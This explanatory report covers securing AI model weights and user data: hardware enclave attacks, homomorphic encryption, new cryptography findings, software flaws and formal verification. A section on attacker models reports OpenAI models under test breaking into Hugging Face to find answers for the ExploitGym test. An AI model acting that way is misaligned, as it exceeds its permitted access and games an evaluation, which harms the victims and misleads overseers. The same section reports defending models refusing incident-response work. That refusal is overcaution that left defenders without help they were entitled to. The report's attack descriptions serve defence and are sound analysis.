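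In a relay, the attacker's machine reads the customer's request and passes it on to the real service, so the customer gets correct answers and nobody notices the attack. According to SC Media, Sardar's research covered seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relays. The article lists Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems. In contrast, *TEE Anchor* (2026) holds that the better designs, which tie the report to the server's own certificate, are open to relays only after a secret key has leaked, which it assumes takes a physical attack. This disagreement matters little in practice as long as the physical attack costs under $1,000.

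Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether each connection's temporary key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. It works without changes to existing programs. A stolen attestation key would presumably defeat it, because it relies on the attestation report being genuine. Other researchers would do the attestation after the encrypted connection is in place. A September 2026 IETF draft examines the weaknesses of doing it during the set-up.

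*TEE Anchor* adds a statement from a known organisation that it owns the machine and keeps it where outsiders can't tamper with it. Some blockchain services have adopted similar checks since TEE.fail, and Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only named processors. These measures address attackers who run a server on their own premises. But they only partly meet the original aim, because customers must again trust the people who run the data centre.

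### What a patch can fix and what needs new chips

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50, a visit to a server with DDR4 memory | Newer servers with DDR5 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, a visit, control of the software | New memory encryption in the processor |
| DDRop | $159 in parts, a visit, control of the software | A freshness check in new processors or memory |
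| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, a device such as a graphics card | Firmware update |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Microcode and firmware updates |
| Diversion and relay | A leaked attestation key, a position on the network | Better protocols, proof of who holds the machine |

A laboratory that keeps its weights in its own building can therefore get useful protection from today's chips. If it installs updates quickly and rejects reports from unknown machines, a remote intruder who takes over a hypervisor will need a new flaw to reach the weights. Until chips with fresh, non-deterministic memory encryption arrive, the laboratory will have to rely on guards, cameras and locked racks to prevent physical attacks. A bribed technician would still be a serious threat, and a laboratory in a rented data centre has less control over who the technicians are.

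Most of the attacks in the table broke the protection of the CPU and its memory, and none had to defeat the GPU's own. But the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, because a virtual machine on the CPU handles the keys, the unencrypted weights and the user's request before the GPU does. Removing the CPU from the trusted computing base would eliminate several of these weaknesses, but the GPU would have to take over the CPU's duties.

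To protect data without trusting the machine's main processor, an AI chip would need to sign a report that the developer and the user could check directly, and handle encryption for both of them itself. The model's weights and the user's request would then pass through the main processor only in encrypted form. The chip would also have to start its own software securely, keep users' data separate and erase it afterwards. For a model spread over many chips, the reports would need to cover the switches and routes between the chips, which Nvidia's reports do not yet do.

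The accelerator would also have to control which commands it accepts. Today it runs whatever the processor sends, so an attacker can combine individually permitted commands into a harmful sequence, known as a composition attack. Thiergart and colleagues suggest it could instead accept only bundles of operations that have been checked in advance. Asad and Grunseid's work on speed suggests this is feasible, since a GPU can already run a whole step of a model from one bundled command.

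Memory might be the easier part to protect. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which would fit in the built-in memory of 11 B200 chips, at 183 GB per chip, with little room left for users' data. If sensitive data never left the sealed packages unencrypted, an attacker could not read it through a board in a memory socket. Any data the accelerator stored outside the packages, such as the saved state of a long conversation, would still need a freshness check.

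The secure weight module would have fixed circuits and an enclosure that resists opening. An accelerator that stopped depending on the processor would be a smaller step and could keep the flexibility that training requires, but it would not protect the data from a state that stole the chip and opened its package in a suitably equipped laboratory.

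## Can encryption remove the need to trust the machine?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The key stays with the user, so someone who opened the chip's package would find only scrambled numbers. FHE already works on small language models, but it is thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. The versions built so far also protect only the user's text and leave the model's weights readable on the server.

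### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

A toy scheme shows how this is possible. The user picks a secret key, here 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the user adds a small random multiple of 10 and then a large random multiple of the key. To decrypt, the user divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

| Digit | With a small multiple of 10 | With a large multiple of the key |
|---|---|---|
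| 3 | 23 | 57 × 1,001 + 23 = 57,080 |
| 2 | 12 | 84 × 1,001 + 12 = 84,096 |

The server receives only 57,080 and 84,096, adds them and returns 141,176. The user divides this by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 35, whose last digit is the answer, 5 (3 + 2). The server can also multiply the two numbers to get 4,800,199,680. Dividing that by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 276, so the user reads 6 (3 × 2). Neither calculation reveals the digits, the answers or the key to the server.

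Anyone could break a scheme with numbers this small. Most work on encrypted language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which hides decimal numbers in a pair of very long polynomials. In a common setting, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers. The server can add two blocks, multiply them position by position, or shift the numbers to new positions, and all of the model's computations have to be built from these three operations.

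### Noise and the step that resets it

The small multiple of 10 is the *noise*. Without it, an encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of the key, and anyone with a few encrypted zeros could probably find the key by computing their greatest common factor.

Noise grows with each calculation. In the example, adding turned 23 and 12 into 35, but multiplying turned them into 276. Once the number passes 1,001, decryption fails. If the server multiplies three encrypted 2s, each with a remainder of 12, the remainder should be 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728, but dividing by 1,001 leaves 727, so the user reads 7 instead of 8.

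CKKS has a similar limit. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes it as a budget of levels, with each multiplication in a sequence using up one. When the budget runs out, the server has to perform *bootstrapping*. In effect, it uses an encrypted copy of the user's key to run the decryption procedure on the block while everything stays encrypted. This produces a new block with the same numbers and much of its budget restored.

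Bootstrapping often takes more running time than any other step. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100, a chip that can do trillions of ordinary multiplications in that time. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort arranging calculations to need fewer bootstraps.

### Why language models are awkward to encrypt

Multiplying a user's text by the weights takes only additions and multiplications, which suits FHE. But between those steps, a transformer (the usual design for language models) applies functions that FHE cannot compute directly. Softmax, for example, requires exponentials and a division to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1.

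The server has to approximate these functions by adding and multiplying. For the exponential, Lim and colleagues give the formula eˣ ≈ (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings. For x = 1, it gives 2.708, compared with the true value of 2.718. For division, the server can improve a guess step by step. To find 1/4, it might start with x = 0.2 and repeatedly replace x with x(2 − 4x), which gives 0.24 and then 0.2496. Each step improves the answer but uses more of the budget.

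An approximation works only within a limited range, and language models sometimes produce numbers far outside the usual range. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) found inputs as large as 2,244 to one function in Meta's Llama models. They reduced the maximum to below 8 by placing a few fixed tokens before the user's text to absorb the extreme values. In *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead look the values up in encrypted tables.

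The approximations now reduce accuracy only slightly, so the remaining problem is mostly speed. In simulations by Park and colleagues, errors of up to about 1 in 4,000 made no measurable difference to how well two Llama models predicted text.

### Splitting the data between computers

*Secure multi-party computation* removes the need to trust any single machine by splitting the data among several. Suppose a user wants two servers to add 7 and 5, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The user splits 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, and 5 into 82 and 23, which add up to 105. The user sends 61 and 82 to one server and 46 and 23 to the other, so each sees only random-looking numbers. The first server adds its numbers to get 43, and the second adds its numbers to get 69. The user then adds 43 and 69 to get 112, and keeps the last two digits, 12.

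Multiplication is harder because the answer depends on products such as 61 × 23, and the two numbers are on different servers. The servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute these products. A language model needs such exchanges in every layer, and each layer has to wait for the previous one. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the volume of data and the constant interaction as the main sources of overhead in this method.

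The method also protects nothing if the servers pool their shares. Two servers in one building can exchange messages quickly, but the same company probably controls both. Servers that belong to different companies in different cities give better protection but communicate more slowly. FHE avoids this trade-off because the user sends one encrypted request to a single server, which does all the computation and returns one encrypted answer.

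### How fast encrypted models run

The 2026 results all use Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading models. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, a set of slides by Park, Park and colleagues, who also wrote the January paper, reports faster results on newer graphics cards.

| System | Model | Chips | Encrypted part of the input | Time to process the input | Time per further token |
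|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | All 128 tokens | 366 s | Not given |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 128 of 130 tokens | 21.6 s | Not given |
| Park and colleagues, paper | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, slides | Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX 5090s | 128 tokens | 15 s | 1 s |

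The slides name Llama-2-7B in the title but Llama-3-8B in the model description, which lists Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The mix-up hardly matters, because the January paper found almost the same speed for both models.

The input stage produces the first token of an answer, so a 200-token answer needs 199 more. The whole answer would take 85 + 199 × 33 = 6,652 seconds (about 1 hour 51 minutes) on the RTX 4090s and 15 + 199 × 1 = 214 seconds (about three and a half minutes) on the RTX 5090s.

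The slides' figure of 1 second per token may be the time for only one of the model's 32 layers. In the January paper, Park and colleagues timed one layer at 1.025 seconds per token and multiplied by 32 to get 33 seconds. New hardware can't explain all of a 33-fold gain, since an RTX 5090 does the relevant arithmetic only about 2.5 times as fast as an RTX 4090. A shorter prompt and better software might account for the rest. But if the slides give the time for one layer, the 200-token answer would take 15 + 199 × 32 = 6,383 seconds, only slightly less than before.

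A graphics card has to read every weight once for each token it writes. Llama-2-7B takes up 14 GB and an RTX 4090 reads about 1,010 GB per second, so without encryption the card can write at most 72 tokens per second and would finish the answer in about 3 seconds. The encrypted version used eight of these cards for 6,652 seconds, which is about 19,000 times as much card time. If the slides are accurate, the ratio for the RTX 5090s is about 1,100.

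*SoK*, a survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), supports the larger figure. Across 20 systems built on CKKS, encrypted models take roughly 10,000 times as long to run as ordinary ones. Only 20% of the systems run an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The others retrain the model, replace parts of it or leave some of the prompt readable. The researchers conclude that encrypted models are still impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer. All four are affiliated with Duality Technologies, which sells FHE products, so they had no commercial reason to make the gap look large.

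Even these times are incomplete. For example, Park and colleagues did not include the step that picks the next token from the model's scores. Lim and colleagues consider fully private text generation an open problem, because nobody has yet combined that step with the others in one efficient system. One part of such a system is an encrypted store of earlier results, so that the server does not repeat work for every token. *Cachemir* (2026) describes one and tests it on models up to Llama-3-8B.

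Larger models would make the wait much longer. A model with a trillion weights has about 140 times as many as Llama-2-7B, so if the time grew in proportion, the slides' 214 seconds would become more than eight hours on the same cards. Many large models save time by using only some of their weights for each token, but a server that works on encrypted text can't determine which weights to use, so it would probably have to use them all.

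But progress has been fast. One 2025 system took 602 seconds per input to run BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, under encryption on an A100 chip. You et al. cut that to 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip, mainly by planning the work better. Three more gains of that size would close a 10,000-fold gap, but much of this one came from improving software that nobody had tuned properly, which is hard to repeat. Some impressive results also depend on batching. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, report 7 seconds per input for BERT-base on a single RTX 5090, but only when the card processes 256 inputs together. Each user would wait half an hour for the whole batch to finish.

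Specialized chips might help, since FHE uses whole-number arithmetic and AI chips are designed for other kinds of arithmetic. In tests by You and colleagues, eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards were faster than eight H100s, which took 25.3 seconds. Closing most of the gap would still take something close to a research breakthrough.

### Encrypting only part, and adding secure hardware

A user can save time by encrypting only the sensitive part of a conversation, because the server handles the rest at normal speed. In an example from the slides, someone looking for a tea house in Taipei discusses preferences with the model unencrypted, then encrypts the last message, which gives the street and the time of the visit. This suits a short secret at the end of a long conversation, but not a doctor's notes, in which nearly every line is private. It also relies on the user to know what is sensitive.

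Another option is to combine FHE with the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that today's chips offer. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls cryptography combined with secure hardware "our most powerful tool" for protecting digital life. Duality, which Goldwasser co-founded, is among the companies that have adopted TEEs for language models, according to Lim and colleagues. This suggests that even a seller of FHE finds it too slow for this job at present.

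A hybrid could work in at least two ways. In the faster one, ordinary chips multiply the encrypted text by the weights, and a TEE that holds the user's key does the rest. The TEE decrypts the intermediate results, computes softmax exactly and encrypts the output, so the system needs neither approximations nor bootstrapping. But anyone who breaks into the TEE gets the key, and an attack such as TEE.fail, which needs less than $1,000 of equipment, might be enough to do that. The user would still have to trust the hardware, though a smaller part of it.

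In the slower design, the whole FHE calculation runs inside the TEE, and only the user has the key. FHE alone keeps data secret but doesn't prove that the server ran the right model. Fan and colleagues, for instance, assume that the server may try to read the data but will follow the rules. The TEE fixes this weakness because attestation could show which program the server ran. If an attacker broke the TEE, the answers might be wrong, but the user's text would stay secret. This design is slow because the whole calculation still uses FHE.

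### What encryption would do for the weights

Fan and colleagues state that they do not try to protect the model's weights, which their server holds in readable form. An intruder who takes over the server can't read the patient's notes but can copy the model. FHE of this kind would not help a laboratory worried about states stealing its weights.

The developer could also encrypt the weights. Nearly every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers, whereas now one is usually a readable weight. Park and colleagues say that operations on two encrypted numbers take much more computation, and they did not time a model with encrypted weights.

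The extra memory is easier to estimate. With the settings that You and colleagues use, an encrypted block has two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients each and holds 32,768 numbers, so each number takes up four coefficients. A coefficient needs roughly 100 bits if the server has only one multiplication left to do, and about 1,400 if it has its full budget of multiplications left. A weight that now takes 2 bytes would therefore take 50 to 700 bytes. A trillion-weight model would grow from 2 terabytes to at least 50 and fill more than 270 Nvidia B200 chips instead of 11.

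Someone would also have to hold the key. A user who held it could read any copy of the encrypted weights they obtained, and a developer who held it could read the user's text. Each could instead hold part of the key, so that decryption needs both, but this would require more communication.

A developer that wanted to protect only its weights might keep the decryption key in a small sealed device, like the ones banks use, that would decrypt only answers. But the device could not easily tell encrypted answers from encrypted weights. For each token, Llama 2 produces 32,000 scores, which fit in one encrypted block of 32,768 values. An intruder who controlled the server could submit a block of weights instead and get them back decrypted. About 214,000 such requests, as many as it takes to generate about 1,070 answers of 200 tokens each, would recover all 7 billion weights. To prevent this, the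 device would have to pick the next token itself and release only that token.

A developer could also use multi-party computation to protect weights by splitting them between two data centres, so that a thief would have to break into both. But a state that can break into one may well be able to break into the other, especially if both run the same software.

Encryption is even further from practical use for weights than for users' text. The secure weight module, which would keep readable weights inside a sealed device, would require difficult hardware engineering but wouldn't slow the model down by a factor of thousands.

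### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Every kind of encryption relies on some mathematical problem being too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch can't fix them, and anyone else with a good enough model could find them too.

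The two companies reported the findings to the US government. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. British officials agree and have confirmed that the discovery is real, according to Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, a collection of reports and reactions.

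Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said after a briefing that people should assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Computers use these methods to agree on a secret key over an open line without any earlier contact, and software makers use them to sign updates. Prince's advice is a cautious basis for planning, but it doesn't show that either method has failed.

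Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves exist. Cryptographers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could break both, and the US standards institute NIST has published *post-quantum* standards that should withstand one. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics.

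The NSA has told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing the switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Some of the work is already done, since most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), but signatures are further behind. The switch requires no new inventions, but companies have to find and replace every use of the old methods.

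The switch can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. An eavesdropper who stored an encrypted connection this year also has the messages the two computers used to agree on a key. Once the eavesdropper can break that key agreement, the whole recording becomes readable. This risk matters less for model weights than for a diagnosis or a diplomatic cable. If a state recorded a transfer of weights today and decrypted it in five years, freely downloadable models would probably have overtaken the stolen one long before.

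If someone broke the signature schemes, they could do a lot of harm from then on, though the break would not expose old recordings. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. An attacker who could forge those signatures could fake reports as TEE.fail does, but without touching any hardware.

### How firm the mathematics under FHE is

On 30 November, a few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate results that are more directly relevant to FHE. They concern *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The security of ML-KEM, ML-DSA and CKKS depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. All three use *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that saves space and time.

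Anthropic's main result is an algorithm for quantum computers that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results two weeks earlier, judged that the attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest version of ML-KEM. CIRG found that the best earlier attacks need much less computation, and even those are impractical. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer would break the old methods far more easily.

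Experts disagree more about the long run. In the blog post *Now It Can Be Told*, quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) argued before the paper came out that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that the field would have to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. Aaronson later added that the computation needed for the attack also rises steeply with the number of components in the lattice (recorded in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Anthropic itself said the work had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards. This is consistent with the joint statement, which was about the undisclosed weaknesses and called them unrelated to the lattice papers.

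The FHE scheme CKKS typically uses a single component of size 65,536 and gains security by making it larger, whereas ML-KEM uses several components of size 256 and gains security by adding more. Against the new attack, making a component larger helps much less than cryptographers had believed. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n is the component size. Leaving out the constants, which are enormous, that is 2²⁵⁶ for a size of 65,536 and 2²⁸⁹ for twice that size. If the running time grew exponentially, doubling the size would double the exponent.

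CIRG assessed the NIST standards, not FHE, so the risk to CKKS is unclear. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, but CIRG expects the attack to improve. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time.

FHE would also be harder to repair than ordinary encryption. A messaging app can switch to unstructured lattices and accept larger keys, or combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. CKKS needs structured lattices to pack thousands of numbers into one block, and would be far slower without them. The provider, which FHE is supposed to protect against, receives every encrypted prompt and can keep it. A hospital that used FHE for patients' notes would therefore be relying on nobody breaking the encryption for as long as the notes were sensitive.

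## Can software be freed of exploitable flaws?

A flaw in a program that handles unencrypted weights can expose them. Programmers can reduce this risk by finding and fixing flaws one at a time, writing in a language that rules out common mistakes, or proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should.

A small example shows how these differ. A server keeps a table of 1,000 entries, numbered 0 to 999. The next slot in its memory, which would be entry 1,000, happens to hold part of a secret key. A user sends a whole number, i, and the program does this:

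```
if i <= 1000: return entry i
otherwise:    return "error"
```

The programmer should have written `i < 1000`. As it is, a user who asks for entry 1,000 gets part of the key. Engineers call this a memory-safety error, because the program reads memory outside the area meant for it.

| Method | Flaws it removes | Flaws it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching | Those that someone finds and then fixes on every machine | Undiscovered flaws, and known ones on unpatched machines |
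| Memory-safe languages | Most reads and writes outside the permitted memory | Errors of logic, such as showing a customer someone else's entry |
| Formal verification | Every violation of the stated specification | Anything the specification omits, and leaks through the hardware |

### Finding flaws before attackers do

On a modern processor, i can take 2⁶⁴ values, and only one of them exposes the key. A tester who tried a million random values a second would need about 585,000 years on average to find it. Testing tools called fuzzers do much better because they try values near the limits and adapt to how the program behaves. But a fuzzer usually detects a flaw only if the program crashes or accesses forbidden memory.

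A program with a logic bug usually keeps running as normal, even when it shows one customer another customer's data. AI models can look for such bugs because they can read code and infer what its programmer intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models for this. The researchers tried them on known bugs, then used them to search for new ones. The simplest methods worked best, so a defender probably doesn't need an elaborate system to start.

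The benefit of searching for flaws depends on which ones the search misses. Suppose a large program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one the defender leaves unfixed.

| Share of flaws the defender fixes | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5% |

Fixing nine flaws in ten hardly slows this attacker. The last few matter most, and nobody knows how many there are. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. A laboratory can search first by running a new model on its own code before anyone else has the model, but it has to keep searching as it writes new code.

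### The PHP race

A fix protects a machine only once it is installed there. This became a problem for much of the web in October 2026 because of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024. The bugs, which were more than a decade old, stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier this year, a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with some help from AI and told the PHP Foundation.

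The PHP fixes came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attack to 17 October and reports that mass activity began soon after the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the corrected package and how to tell that it had installed. The official fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run outdated versions, and some of those presumably had no official fix to install.

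Accounts of the damage differ. Whittaker wrote nine days after the release that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) took a darker view. The milder account fits better with the worldwide patching described in *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), although a careful intruder would not have announced a success. Five days after the release, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that could let attackers run code, which received no emergency patch.

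The two-year delay is more worrying than the four days. PHP's small team of volunteer maintainers made a defensible decision in 2024, since they couldn't fix everything and these bugs looked harmless. Most large projects have a backlog of bugs that somebody once judged unexploitable. AI makes it easy to retest those judgements, for attackers as much as for maintainers.

A laboratory with a good inventory of its software could have patched PHP within hours and avoided most of the attacks. Official patches would not have helped it between 17 and 21 October.

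### When the attacker is a model

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, which gives some idea of how capable attackers have become. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July and reports that the models were looking for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

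A model can carry out a real intrusion against a technically competent company, at least when its safeguards are reduced, and the victim may mistake it for a criminal. The victim did notice the intrusion, but as far as anyone knows, the models weren't trying especially hard to stay hidden, whereas a state's operators would be.

Fortune reports that Hugging Face's staff, responding to the breach, first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The staff then switched to a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that such models also help defenders. That argument holds only if defenders can get the models to help during an attack.

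### Languages that rule out whole classes of flaw

Programmers don't need to search for memory errors one at a time if the language doesn't allow them. The faulty program above reveals the key if it is written in C, the old language of most operating systems. Rust adds a check to each access, so the same program in Rust stops with an error when a user asks for entry 1,000. The user can still disrupt the service this way, but doesn't get the key.

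Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory-safety errors. If the same share held for OpenSSL's 21 high-severity flaws, a memory-safe version would still have had about six, or one every 17 months instead of one every five months. That would be a large improvement, but a patient state could still wait for the next flaw.

Google got much of the benefit of memory-safe languages in its Android phone software without rewriting the old code. It wrote most new code in these languages, and the share of Android's flaws that were memory-safety errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so the programmers mainly had to avoid adding new ones.

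Waiting for old code to mature takes years, which a laboratory may not have. A complete rewrite is faster, and AI has made it much cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

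GitHub's bill comes to about 15 cents a line. At that price, AI could translate the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines for $6 million. The real cost would be far higher, because kernel code depends on the quirks of thousands of devices and someone would have to test it on them. But the price would be unusual for a government programme only if it reached about $600 million, a hundred times the estimate.

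Since 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA has run TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme that aims to automate the translation to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (June 2025), advice to the White House from the think tank IFP, called for federal funding for automated rewriting of critical code before "superhuman AI hackers" appear. Companies have since started large rewrites for their own reasons, which suggests that funding for the translation itself is no longer the main obstacle. Public money would be better spent on old, widely used software that has no owner.

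A program translated into Rust can still have exploitable flaws. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", and programmers translating in a hurry may do this often. A Rust program may also call libraries written in C. A faithful translation also preserves logic errors, so the Rust version of the server would still return entry 500 to the wrong customer.

### How safe is the code that AI writes?

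AI can also introduce flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that a programmer could solve safely or unsafely. In 45% of cases the model's code contained a well-known type of security flaw, and newer and larger models did little better than older and smaller ones.

That figure probably overstates the problem now. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, it chose tasks with a known risk of them, and the models it tested are more than a year old. A model that can find subtle bugs in other people's code can also check its own if asked. But a company that produces ten times as much code with half as many flaws per line has five times as many flaws. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into secure code generation fifth in importance, ahead of auditing and the secure weight module.

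Human reviewers can't read 49,000 new lines of code a day. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, suggests that AI should instead prove that the code it writes is correct, and would then prefer AI-written code to handwritten code with its bugs.

### A proof about one bounds check

To prove something about the server's program, an engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the table of entries it might be:

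1. If i is less than 1,000, the program returns entry i.
2. If i is 1,000 or more, the program returns "error".
3. The program never reads table memory outside entries 0 to 999.

The proof for the corrected program, with `i < 1000`, has two cases. If i is less than 1,000, the check passes and the program reads entry i. Since i is a whole number and can't be negative, that entry lies between 0 and 999. If i is 1,000 or more, the check fails, and the program returns "error" without reading the table. These cases cover every possible i, so the proof holds for all 2⁶⁴ values without anyone testing them.

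The proof fails for the faulty program at i = 1,000, where the check passes but the program reads forbidden memory. Engineers therefore often find a program's flaw while trying to prove the program correct.

A small, heavily examined program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof, which makes AI well suited to writing proofs. Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

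The checker can't detect errors in the specification. If the engineer repeats the programmer's mistake and allows entries 0 to 1,000, the faulty program has a valid proof and still exposes the key. Even the correct specification above has no rule about which customer may see which entry, so the proof holds for a program that shows every entry to every customer.

Hardware can also leak the key without making the proof false, because the specification covers only what the program does. To save time, a processor predicts how a check will turn out and starts on the next step early. If it wrongly predicts that i = 1,000 will pass, it fetches the key, then finds the mistake and discards the result. The fetch leaves a trace in the processor's fast memory, which an attacker may be able to detect by timing later reads. Researchers published attacks of this kind, named Spectre, in 2018.

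### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Proving software correct used to take too much work for nearly everyone. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate of 435 lines of code per person-year, the Linux kernel would take about 92,000 person-years, and the real figure would be higher because larger programs have more parts that affect each other.

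AI first made experts several times faster at verifying software. In June, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind the proof language Lean, reported that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, had verified a key safety component of the programming language Move in 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months. Claude handled the repairs and routine cases, while Sergey supplied new proof strategies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a similar case, a compiler proof that took about 96 hours instead of several months.

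In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing widely used free software. Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed it input and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a theorem stating that, for any input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

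Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person will ever read them or needs to, because the proof checker Rocq has checked them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text files. Claude went beyond ruling out crashes in the Linux kernel's compression code and proved that the code follows the published standard for the format.

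### What the 123 proofs leave out

Eliminating memory errors from these libraries is useful because programs use them to read files from strangers. But the theorems cover less than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They apply only to the entry points that the fuzz tests use, and they don't rule out logic bugs, except those that trigger an internal check. Claude failed on some targets and had to change the code of others first, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original versions of those.

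The proofs also describe a simplified computer, in which each program runs on a RISC-V processor as a single thread (one sequence of steps at a time) with all its libraries built in. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, a more complicated support library, separately.

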